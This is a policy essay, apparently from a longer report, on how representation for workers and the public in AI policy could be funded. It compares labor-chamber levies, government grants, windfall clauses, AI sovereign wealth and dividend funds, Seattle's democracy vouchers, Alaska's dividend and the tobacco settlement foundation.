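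Freedom Party voters can fairly object that they have to help pay for arguments against their party's policies, and that a vote every five years is little consolation to a permanent minority. But if contributions were voluntary, the chamber's income could collapse even if most employees wanted the chamber to continue, because employees could benefit from its work without paying.

Compulsory contributions don't protect the chamber's income from AI either. If the wages subject to the levy fell by 30%, its income would drop from €653 million to about €457 million, while more people would be asking for help. The ceiling on contributions would reduce the loss slightly if high earners were hit hardest, because the chamber collects nothing on pay above the ceiling. Parliament could solve the problem by charging the levy on company profits or AI spending, but the chamber would then depend on a tax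 that AI companies and their customers had strong reasons to oppose.

### Grants from the public budget

Germany also pays directly for work on AI and employees' rights. The federal research ministry funds HUMAINE, a research center in Bochum whose *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026) is an annotated model agreement that a works council can adapt instead of drafting its own. The agreement appears on the website of an office that the local university runs with the metalworkers' union, IG Metall. The labor ministry earlier funded *Künstliche Intelligenz und betriebliche Mitbestimmung* (Köhne, von Richthofen and Send, 2023), a study of the difficulties that employee representatives face with AI and what they can do about them.

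This money makes existing representatives more effective but doesn't pay anyone to campaign. A ministry can easily defend funding a template that helps companies introduce AI without a dispute. A grant to an organization that attacks the government's own AI policy would be much harder to defend, as environmental groups in Brussels have found.

The European Union gives environmental groups around €15 million a year in operating grants, which pay for rent and salaries instead of a particular project. The grants are meant to keep groups with few wealthy backers involved in EU policy. Some of the work programs that applicants submitted included plans to lobby members of the European Parliament. Conservative members accused the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, of paying activists to lobby the parliament for the Commission's environmental policies.

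The Commission quickly gave way, telling grantees in late 2024 that the work it funded shouldn't include lobbying aimed at particular EU officials or politicians. In January 2025 the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, admitted that some of the agreements had been inappropriate. A motion against the funding failed by one vote in the parliament's environment committee that spring. The European Court of Auditors also criticized the Commission in 2025 for not accounting clearly for EU money given to NGOs, including money for advocacy.

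The critics had a point, because a government that pays groups to support its own proposals can make a policy look more popular than it is. The groups answered that they had written their own plans and that industry spends far more on lobbying. Better disclosure would have addressed much of the complaint. But a grant program that survives by one vote is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff. AI companies would also have far more money for a similar fight than these groups' opponents had.

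Organizations that take public money can stay politically active. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004), by Mark Chaves, Laura Stephens and Joseph Galaskiewicz, found that US congregations and Minneapolis-St. Paul nonprofits with government funding were at least as politically active as those without it. However, some of that activity may have been asking for more funding, and the data wouldn't include groups that had closed after losing a grant.

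### If the state needs fewer taxpayers

Governments may become less willing to pay for representation as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. A state that depends on taxing wages wants people to have jobs and has to worry about their cooperation, but it would have to worry about AI companies instead if a few of them paid most of its taxes.

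Most rich countries are far from that point. According to the European Commission, taxes and social contributions on labor provide about half of all tax revenue in the European Union. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than 80% of federal revenue, though some of the income tax falls on investments.

Suppose a country collects €100 billion in revenue, half of it from taxes on labor, and the labor tax base shrinks by 30%. Labor taxes fall from €50 billion to €35 billion, and total revenue falls to €85 billion, 41% of it from labor. To fill the gap, the government would have to collect 30% more from everything else, and labor's share would then be 35%. The labor tax base would have to shrink by 80% for labor to provide only a tenth of the original €100 billion.

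A government would still care about workers after a 30% fall. It would be short of money, with more unemployed people to support and AI profits as the obvious thing to tax. It might then tax AI companies heavily, and even fund groups that demanded such taxes. But it would also have a new reason to dislike anything that slowed those companies' growth. A works council expert who delayed an AI system by six months would look more expensive to a finance minister counting on tax from that system.

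### What oil states show

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares this future to countries that depend on oil revenue. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. He suggested that oil money weakens demands for accountability by letting rulers keep taxes low and buy support, and that it also pays for security forces.

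Comparisons between countries can mislead, since Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in much more than oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed countries over time, some from well before they produced any oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely on it. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil harmed democracy only from about 1980, because much of the money hadn't reached rulers until governments in many producing countries took the profits from foreign oil companies.

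If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money. Oil has mostly strengthened governments against their citizens. AI profits go first to private companies, so a government that depended on those profits might struggle to stand up to the companies and also neglect everyone else.

Norway was a stable democracy with strong unions before it found oil, and it remained one, which is encouraging for countries that build strong institutions before AI revenue arrives. But Norway has always needed its people to work, and most Norwegians still pay income tax. Kuwait is closer to the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Its citizens pay no income tax, and most of those with jobs work for the state. Despite the oil, they had an unusually outspoken parliament for decades, until the emir suspended it in 2024. Kuwaitis are still well off but now have less say in how they are governed.

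The comparison with oil states probably understates the effects of full automation, because oil states still need teachers, officials and soldiers, and AI could eventually replace many of them too. Short of full automation, the evidence gives good reason to worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' taxes, but it doesn't suggest that they will all behave alike.

### The White House accord

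A government can side with AI owners long before it depends on their taxes. AI investment supports economic growth and share prices, and a government that sees AI as a contest with a foreign rival will hesitate to burden its own companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He called the accord "morally binding," but no court can enforce it.

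An auditor may catch a company that ignores its own safety rules, which would help keep people from losing influence to AI systems. The commitments do much less to keep people from losing influence to AI owners, because none of them gives employees or the public a way to bargain with the companies. In Germany, an outsider also examines AI, but that outsider advises representatives elected by the employees, and the employer is legally required to pay. The United States could have asked the six companies to fund something similar, but it accepted promises about how they would supervise themselves.

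Federal and state governments in the US can take opposing positions on AI. California, where many of the leading developers are based, passed its law on firing by AI while the White House was trying to block state AI laws. Having AI companies within its borders makes a government cautious about restraining them, but it can still protect workers when unions are strong enough to demand it.

### Countries without leading AI developers

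Governments in countries such as Austria have fewer domestic AI owners to protect, and they can lose tax revenue when employers buy foreign AI. In Germany, taxes and social contributions make up about 48% of the cost of employing an average single worker, according to the OECD. For an employee who costs a company €60,000 a year, the state therefore collects about €29,000. If the company replaces the employee with American software for €15,000 and keeps the other €45,000 as profit, a 30% profit tax brings in €13,500. The state loses more than half its revenue from the job and may also have to pay unemployment benefit.

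A German software supplier would improve this only slightly at first. Even if the whole €15,000 were taxable profit, the state would collect only another €4,500. But if AI companies became powerful enough to charge €45,000 for the same software, Germany would collect €18,000 in total with a German supplier and only €4,500, all from the employer, with a foreign one. Other countries therefore have more reason to resist AI owners when those owners keep more of the gains.

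These governments can require companies on their territory to pay for works councils, experts or a chamber of labor, wherever the software comes from. But the employers who buy the software are local, and they have lobbyists and votes too. Bitkom's request to narrow works councils' rights, for example, came from inside Germany. A government may also worry that strict rules will make its companies less competitive than foreign ones.

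Foreign governments can also apply pressure on behalf of their technology companies. In June 2025 Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies, most of them American, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that taxed AI companies to fund their critics could expect similar pressure. The European Union has a better chance of resisting because its market is too large for most AI companies to abandon, although its members would have to agree.

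Poorer countries may have the strongest interest in funding this representation but the least money to do it. The Philippines, for example, could lose call center work to AI developed elsewhere. It could put a levy on the wages of its remaining call center workers, but it can't easily tax a foreign AI company that replaces them. Even a government willing to fund representation couldn't do much in the countries where the AI companies are based. US law bans foreign money in American elections, and an advocacy group in Washington that took a foreign government's money might have to register as that government's agent.

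## Public windfall and dividend funds: proposals and precedents

An AI windfall fund would hold unusually large AI profits, or shares in AI companies, for public benefit. It could pay individuals a regular sum, called an AI dividend. It could also pay for organized representation, though few of the people proposing these funds have suggested that. The money would come from AI's gains, whereas a levy on wages shrinks when AI takes jobs. Government budgets are another possible source, but a finance minister who counts on taxes from AI companies may not want to fund those companies' critics.

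### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company that doesn't expect to earn such profits gives up little by signing, so the best time to ask is before anyone gets rich. The payment depends on how large the company's profits are compared with the output of the whole world economy. The proposal includes an illustrative schedule, which works like income tax bands:

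| Profits as a share of world output | Share of the profits in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5 trillion in profit in a year when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, up to the $2.68 trillion threshold, which is $24.12 billion. It owes 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profits.

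At profits closer to today's levels, the clause yields very little. If world output is $120 trillion, a company with profits of $200 billion owes 1% of the $80 billion above the threshold, or $800 million. The 20% band would begin at $1.2 trillion, several times more than any company has earned in a year. By the time a company reached that band, AI could have displaced many people, and the company would have had years to spend its money on politics.

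O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the money. They want the distributor to be effective, accountable and legitimate in the public's eyes, but also acceptable enough to developers that they will sign. That last condition probably rules out much funding for groups that want to limit developers' power.

Proponents of the windfall clause concede that a tax might be better overall. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a middle way for cases where taxes may not be enough. The clause needs the consent of a few companies instead of a majority in Congress, and it could send money abroad to people a US tax would not help, such as a call center worker in Manila.

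Signing has become more expensive, however. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning windfall profits by 2060. For a company that now puts its chance at 20%, the expected cost is about $13 billion, even if the profits come no sooner. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first ones, and pledged everything above the cap to its nonprofit. Its 2025 restructuring replaced the cap with ordinary shares before the nonprofit had received anything from it. A company that readily promises profits it doesn't expect to earn will want to renegotiate once they look likely.

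### Who would own the shares

The main proposals of 2026 would give the public shares in AI companies, or savings that include them. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI work so that the tax covered only that part. In a June survey described in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), about seven in ten Americans supported having companies hand over half their stock.

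OpenAI called in April for a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that the company didn't specify where the fund's first money would come from, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier suggested an annual tax of 2.5% of large companies' value, payable in shares. By July he was proposing a single transfer of shares instead. Altman and colleagues had proposed that each leading US developer put 5% of its shares into a fund like Alaska's, according to a Financial Times story relayed in *Presse*, a German-language wire report on cash.ch.

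Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) proposes individual investment accounts that would build on the accounts the government already opens for children. They would eventually cover all working-age adults and could hold shares in AI companies. Under President Trump, the government has been buying stakes in companies without a new fund. When TIME asked Trump whether he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

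| Proposal | Owner | Who would govern it | What people would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A distributor nobody has chosen yet | Not settled | Spending on the common good |
| Sanders bill | A federal fund with half the stock | Seven people nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate | About $1,000 a year each, by Sanders's estimate, and public services |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A public fund, perhaps with 5% of each developer | Not settled | A share of the returns |
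| Anthropic's capital accounts | Each account holder | Not settled | Savings to draw on for retraining or moving |
| Federal stakes | The federal government | The administration of the day | Nothing directly |

Sanders's figure of $1,000 per person is optimistic. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check from AI* gives an estimate of $7 trillion for the fund, and the bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of that a year, or $350 billion. Paying $1,000 to about 340 million people would use nearly all of it and leave little for the education, health care and housing that the bill also promises. The fund also couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. If those came to 1% of the companies' value, roughly what large US companies pay on average, each person would get about $200. The fund could use its shareholder votes to press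 for higher dividends, but Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't make a profit yet.

Hill and Menke write in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that the 5% stake Altman proposes would be worth about $800 billion across six companies. A fund that spent 5% of this each year could pay about $120 a person annually. Hill and Menke say Altman wants a fund that the government gradually spends, but the comparison with Alaska implies a permanent one. A permanent fund would be much better for paying for representation, because organizers need salaries year after year.

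Anthropic's proposals focus more on income than on ownership. Its framework ties each set of policies to a level of unemployment and reserves the boldest for when the rate exceeds its historical peaks. For that scenario, Anthropic lists taxes on AI use, sovereign wealth funds and a basic income as candidates, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI*, reports that Dario Amodei would consider funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. The capital accounts would start earlier because they need years to grow. They would give people assets but, like other scattered shareholdings, little influence over a company.

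Only the Sanders bill would give the public real power over the companies. Its commission could block decisions it thought would harm people, including by causing widespread job loss. The legal scholars who first proposed the tax wanted the public to have a voice inside the companies as well as revenue (LPE Project, *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*). But a president who opposed any slowdown in AI could nominate commissioners who agreed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) points to rulers in Russia and Saudi Arabia who use sovereign wealth funds for their own purposes. It considers abuse on that scale unlikely in the United States, but the warning still applies to the commission because the public can't vote it out.

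Congress has adopted none of these plans. The Sanders bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's own ideas "early and exploratory."

### One percent of a dividend

An annual dividend of $1,000 for each of 250 million adults would cost $250 billion a year. Recipients could afford to give $10 to an organization that represents them, but the free-rider problem would remain.

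If the law instead set aside 1% for representation before paying anyone, each adult would receive $990 and representation would receive $2.5 billion a year. That is 25 times the yearly amount Humanity AI's ten foundations promised, and more than 20 times what the two AI election networks spent on the 2026 midterms. At the same rate, Altman's much smaller fund would provide $400 million a year if it paid out $40 billion a year.

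The published proposals would pay people, fund public services or, in Sanders's case, give a commission votes inside companies. As reported, none of them reserves anything for organizations that people could run themselves. Paying people is still worthwhile, because someone with an extra $1,000 can miss a day's work for a rally or hold out a little longer for a better job. But these payments don't in themselves provide anyone to read draft regulations or attend hearings.

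Some people would object to losing $10 to advocates they disagree with, so the law could let them ask for it back. Most people tend to leave a default alone. If a third asked for refunds, $1.67 billion a year would remain.

### Who would spend the money

The simplest arrangement would give a fixed share of the fund to an independent body, which would make grants. Dividend recipients could elect its board, much as Austrian employees elect the assemblies of their Chamber of Labor. If the president appointed the board, the administration could end up controlling it.

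The body would also need protection from Congress. In 1974 Congress created the Legal Services Corporation, which funds lawyers for poor people in civil cases. Some of these lawyers brought class actions that embarrassed state governments and large employers. In 1996 Congress cut the corporation's budget by about 30% and barred the groups it funds from class actions and most lobbying, even if other donors paid for the work. The corporation still helps many people with evictions and benefits, but it has largely lost the ability to pay for cases that change the rules for everyone. A share set in permanent law would be safer than an annual appropriation, though a later Congress could still repeal it or attach conditions.

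A levy would work without a wealth fund. Anthropic's list of possible taxes includes levies on AI companies' revenue, on computing power, and on tokens, the units of text that AI models process. If AI companies had $250 billion in revenue, a 1% levy would raise the same $2.5 billion. The money could go straight to an elected body, as in Austria. Unlike a levy on wages, this levy would raise more as companies replaced people with AI. The companies would probably pass some of the cost on to customers, but at 1% few would notice.

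The third method is to give each person a voucher to assign to an organization they choose. An office worker could assign $10 to a union, a retired person to a consumer group, and a parent to a campaign about AI in schools. This would reduce channeling because no committee would decide which organizations deserved the money. Each organization would have to keep the support of many people instead of one program officer.

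### Seattle's democracy vouchers

Seattle has tried something similar in its elections. Voters approved the plan in 2015, and residents first used it in 2017. Each eligible resident can get four $25 vouchers to give to candidates for city office who accept limits on fundraising and spending. A small property tax, initially $3 million a year, pays for the program.

The results are more encouraging for candidates than for participation. In *The effects of public campaign funding* (2022), Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with other cities and estimated that its voucher program increased total contributions by 53% and the number of donors by 350%. The number of candidates rose by 86%, and incumbents did worse. Other changes in Seattle during those years may have contributed, but such a large rise in donors is hard to explain without the vouchers.

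Yet fewer than 4% of eligible residents used their vouchers in 2017. The share peaked below 10% in 2021 and fell to about 5% in 2023. Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that voucher users were more representative of the city than cash donors. Voucher users were still older, whiter and better off than voters as a whole. Giving people money to donate doesn't make them follow city politics, and AI policy may interest them even less until it affects their own jobs.

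If 250 million adults each received a $10 voucher and 8% assigned theirs, organizations would receive $200 million and $2.3 billion would remain unassigned. The fund could divide the rest in proportion to their choices, but that would let an unrepresentative 8% direct all the money. It might be better to allocate part of the money through vouchers and let an elected board allocate the remainder.

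Vouchers also don't limit what opponents spend. Amazon gave about $1.5 million to a business committee in Seattle's 2019 council elections. Most of the candidates the committee backed lost, probably in part because of a backlash against Amazon, but a company can learn to spend less conspicuously. With AI vouchers, a developer might set up a friendly "workers' alliance" and advertise for people's $10 vouchers. The program would need a rule, like the US ban on employers funding unions, that barred groups from taking vouchers while an AI company supported them.

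Property owners sued over the tax that funds Seattle's voucher program, arguing that it forced them to pay for other people's political speech. Washington's Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in 2019. In 2025 the city's voters renewed the tax for another ten years, although most of them had never used a voucher.

### Alaska's voters and their dividend

Alaska has paid a dividend for longer than any other state. Voters created its Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and the fund paid its first dividend, of $1,000, in 1982. Schena puts the fund at $91 billion and the 2026 dividend at $1,200. Nearly every resident qualifies after a year in the state.

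The dividend created a large group of people who would defend it. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government services, and about 83% said no. For years afterwards, few politicians wanted to use the money.

Then the price of oil collapsed. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker faced a huge deficit and vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that the law set the amount by a formula. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the legislature had to approve the dividend every year like any other spending, and that the governor could veto it.

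Voters did respond. Walker gave up his reelection campaign in 2018 after falling far behind, and Mike Dunleavy won the race on a promise to pay the full dividend. To afford it, Dunleavy tried to cut funding for schools, health care and the state university, which set off a campaign to remove him from office. The legislature refused to pay the full amount and has fought over the dividend almost every year since, with payments ranging from $992 to more than $3,200. The old formula is still in the law, but the state hasn't followed it since 2015. In 2025 it would have produced a dividend of around $3,800, but the state paid $1,000.

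Alaska's dividend has survived, but its defenders couldn't protect its size. Almost everyone wanted the money, but many also wanted the state to spend on schools and roads, and no large membership organization could bargain over the balance for them. Alaskans relied instead on elections and on a few politicians who made the dividend their cause.

In 2014 Alaska voters kept a tax cut for oil producers, and in 2020 about 58% rejected a proposal to raise oil taxes. The oil companies spent many times more than their opponents on both campaigns. This doesn't prove that the spending decided the results, because some voters may have worried about jobs. But the Permanent Fund dividend didn't give residents an organization that could match the companies' spending, and it didn't lead them to make the companies pay more.

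### What tobacco companies had to pay for

The 1998 tobacco settlement funded a new organization. Many US states had sued the largest cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers. In the settlement, four companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to finance a foundation to reduce youth smoking, first called the American Legacy Foundation and now the Truth Initiative. State officials chose the first six directors, who chose the rest, so the companies had no seat on the board.

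The cigarette companies owed the foundation $250 million over ten years. They also owed about $1.45 billion over five years for public education, most of which went into a campaign called "truth." Its ads told teenagers that the companies had manipulated and lied to people. A foundation that depended on the companies' goodwill would not have run these ads.

Matthew Farrelly and colleagues measured the effect in 2005, in *Evidence of a Dose–Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence*. They used annual surveys of students in grades 8, 10 and 12 to compare areas where the ads reached many teenagers with areas where they reached few, accounting for differences such as cigarette prices. Smoking among students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18% in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues attributed about 22% of that fall, or about 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign,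 which meant some 300,000 fewer young smokers.

Some of the researchers worked for the foundation. The ads were also not assigned to areas at random, so teenagers in areas with more of them might have been giving up cigarettes faster anyway. But smoking fell more where exposure was greater, as one would expect if the ads worked. This is stronger evidence of results than most advocacy groups can offer.

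The settlement prohibited the foundation from "vilification" of tobacco companies and from personal attacks. In one of the foundation's radio ads, a man phoned Lorillard, one of the four companies, and offered to sell it dog urine, because urine and cigarettes both contain urea. Lorillard threatened to sue under these terms. The foundation went to court first, in 2002, and Delaware's Supreme Court ruled in its favor in 2006. The foundation could afford more than four years of litigation because it already had hundreds of millions of dollars.

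Another clause did much more damage by requiring the companies to keep paying for public education after 2003 only if the firms in the settlement held at least 99.05% of the US cigarette market. Those firms had raised prices to cover their settlement payments, which helped small firms outside the settlement undercut them. Their share fell below the threshold, and the education payments stopped. The foundation has kept operating on its investments, but it lost $300 million a year, its main source of income, just as evidence was appearing that the campaign worked.

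The foundation also couldn't lobby or take part in elections, so other groups had to campaign for smoking bans and higher cigarette taxes. A settlement with AI companies could allow lobbying and require payment for as long as a company sells AI. But the tobacco companies agreed to pay only because they faced ruinous lawsuits. The attorneys general who approved OpenAI's restructuring had some leverage of this kind, but they used it to obtain oversight conditions, not an independent foundation for the public.

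### Would people with a dividend still restrain AI?

If people live partly on AI profits, they may stop supporting anything that reduces those profits. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. Altman made his 5% proposal as Washington was becoming less friendly to AI companies, which fits this suspicion.

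The effect on ordinary people may be weaker than it sounds. In the example used earlier, a rule was worth $50 a year to each of 200 million people and cost five AI firms a total of $5 billion. If the public owned half of each firm, it would bear $2.5 billion of the cost, or $12.50 a person, and each person would still gain $37.50. With that half share, people would turn against a rule only if it cost the companies more than twice what the public gained, and there would be a good case for rejecting such a rule anyway.

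This calculation works less well for influence than for money, because a right to bargain over AI has no obvious price, while a dividend is an exact sum. A worker earning $60,000 wouldn't give up a law that protected their job to save $100 of dividend. But someone who has already lost their job, or never had one, has no salary to protect. As AI displaces more people, more of them may come to see the dividend as their main political interest.

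Governments seem more vulnerable. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict. The company warned that it might then miss a payment of about $2.6 billion to the states. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, whose offices had been suing the company a few years before, asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did. The money led these states to protect the company when their own budgets were at risk, but many of them went on raising cigarette taxes and banning smoking in restaurants.

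The federal government already has this problem, though on a smaller scale than it would under the Sanders bill, which would give it half of every large AI company. According to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, its stake in the chipmaker Intel was worth as much as $61 billion before it fell with the share price to about $41 billion. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a government that owns shares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

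An organization funded by 1% of the dividend would face the conflict most directly. If a law cut AI profits by 10%, each adult would lose $100, but the organization would lose $250 million a year and might have to lay off staff. Congress could weaken the link between the organization's income and AI profits by giving it a fixed sum that rises with inflation, or shares that it had to sell within a few years. Alaska's fund already spreads its money across many investments, so next year's dividend depends little on this year's oil price. Sanders doesn't want his fund to sell its shares because it would lose the votes that come with them. The commission can keep most of the stock and the votes while a separate endowment for representation sells its portion and buys other investments.

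## How far patrons' interests converge as AI wealth concentrates

An organization funded by AI profits loses income when it succeeds in reducing them. Most other patrons have a similar problem, though often a much milder one. The table compares the patrons on the four questions and shows which kind of loss each would probably pay to oppose.

| Patron | Funding base, and what AI does to it | Effect on the patron if advocacy succeeds | Who can cut off the money | Who it answers to | Loss it would pay to oppose |
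|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor unions | Dues, which shrink if members lose jobs or pay | Mostly gains | Members who leave | Members, through elections | To AI owners, mainly at work |
| Humanity AI's foundations | Endowments, which grow in an AI boom | Small fall in investments | Trustees; Congress can tax or restrict them | Trustees, who usually choose their successors | To AI owners, cautiously |
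| Future of Life Institute | A cryptocurrency gift; little effect | Little | Its board | Its board | Mainly to AI systems |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | Very large fall in assets | Directors, most of whom also run the company | Directors, with oversight by two attorneys general | Mainly to AI systems |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | Very large fall in assets | Anthropic | Anthropic's board | Unknown; no grants yet |
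| Anthropic's founders and staff | Their own shares | Less to keep or give away | Each donor, until the gift is final | Nobody | Mainly to AI systems |
| Leading the Future | AI investors and executives | Donors lose | Donors | Donors | Neither |
| Public First | An AI company, AI safety donors, some secret donors | Mixed | Donors | Donors | To AI systems |
| Government grants | Taxes, which may come to depend on AI profits | Slower growth, perhaps less revenue | Ministers and legislators | Voters | Either, within limits |
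| Funding required by law | Employers' money in Germany, wages in Austria | Employees gain, employers may lose | Parliament | Employees, through elections | To AI owners, mainly at work |
| AI windfall and dividend funds | AI profits or shares, which grow with AI | Its own income falls | Legislators, or companies that break a promise | Depends on the design | Neither so far |

The patrons whose money grows fastest with AI are mostly owners of AI companies, and the patrons most willing to oppose those owners mostly live on wages. Ordinary foundations fall between the two groups. German works councils are an exception because employers have to pay for them, and Guardrails Alliance is a partial exception because it combines money from unions, parents and technology employees.

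### The convergence argument

If AI keeps making its owners richer, almost everyone who can afford to pay for advocacy might eventually be an AI owner or depend on one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Patronage follows wealth.
2. Wealth is moving to AI owners.
3. AI owners do not fund challenges to their own position.
4. Therefore, challenges to AI owners lose funding.

None of the premises is true without exception, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how large the exceptions are.

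Wealth limits what a patron can spend, but laws and habits largely determine how much of that wealth reaches advocates. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend as little as 0.8% of its wealth in a year, while Austrian employees pay their Chamber of Labor more than €600 million a year because the law requires it.

However, total wealth understates the political advantage of a few rich people over many poorer ones, who still face the free-rider problem.

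### How concentrated the wealth is

The best US figures cover all wealth, not AI wealth alone. Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026) reports that the richest 1% of households' share is the highest since the Federal Reserve's records began in 1989, and that the poorer half of households hold 2.3%. Világgazdaság's *Már nem elég tehetősnek lenni Amerikában* (2026), which uses Federal Reserve data, reports that the richest 0.1%, about 137,000 households, owned around $28 trillion in June 2026 and had gained almost $4 trillion on the stock market over the previous year. The poorer half of the country owns about $4 trillion in total.

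Share ownership is even more concentrated. The richest 1% own half of all equities and the richest tenth own 87%, according to a Motley Fool summary of Federal Reserve data on the website of KBEW 98 Country, a radio station. The poorer half of households hold 1.1% of shares and mutual funds (Federal Reserve, *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). The richest 0.1% held $13.3 trillion in early 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026), which works out to roughly 24% of the total.

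These figures include shares in supermarkets and railways, but AI has driven much of the recent rise. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) connects the AI rally to stocks' record 33% share of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom. Anthropic's founders are a more direct example, each now worth over $20 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Twenty billion dollars equals the combined wealth of about 317,000 average households from the poorer half of the country.

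Gioino (2026) reports in *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* that 29 people hold more than a quarter of all billionaires' wealth, up from 7% in 2017. Not all of them owe their money to AI, but a few people that wealthy are enough to change who funds politics.

The income data are less alarming. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that the median family's income rose 7% after inflation while the average fell 6%, so income inequality decreased slightly. The survey measures the previous year's income, and 2021 was unusually good for investors, which may explain part of the fall in top incomes. Most families' wealth also grew. But fewer families had a stake in the boom, as the share owning any stock fell from 58% to 56%, according to The Ritz Herald's *Typical U.S. Family Income Jumps 7 Percent While the Average Falls*. The median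 holding among owners rose 36%, to $77,400.

AI owners could also lose much of what they have gained. The richest 0.1% lost about $350 billion on their shares in the first quarter of 2026. The market value of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, has fallen from $2.1 trillion on its first day of trading to about $1.95 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing not to expect revenue to keep growing at recent rates, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If cheap open-source models force prices down, more of AI's benefits will go to customers.

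Fortunes made elsewhere can come to depend on AI when their holders invest in AI companies. Reed Hastings made his fortune at Netflix and now sits on Anthropic's board. Financial Express reports that a donor-advised fund he established expressed a non-binding interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares. If it bought them, charitable money that had little to do with AI would depend on an AI developer's share price. Wealth is moving toward AI owners, but nobody knows how long this will last or how much they will keep.

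### Whether owners pay for their own opposition

AI owners have funded community groups that criticize them and campaigns for safety rules. None of their known gifts was specifically for a campaign to move profits or power from AI owners as a class to everyone else. Uber set a similar limit with its drivers' guild. Evidence about AI is still limited because AI owners haven't given away most of the money they have promised.

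Competition keeps some patrons' interests from converging, as the rival election networks showed. It can also make an owner want a law that binds the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company will let in outside evaluators on its own but won't slow development unless the whole industry does. A company in that position could benefit from paying for a campaign to slow the industry down, because it could then be careful without losing customers to rivals.

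Some owners also give against their financial interest, so the convergence argument holds only if nearly every large owner refuses to fund organizing. Each of the seven founders' pledges was worth about $16 billion at the offering price. One founder could spend 1% of that, or $160 million, on organizing displaced workers even if the other six disapproved. That is more than Humanity AI's ten foundations promised per year.

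Advocates would be unwise to count on finding a sympathetic founder, given the kind of person who joins an AI company early. If they did find one, they would depend on one person's patience.

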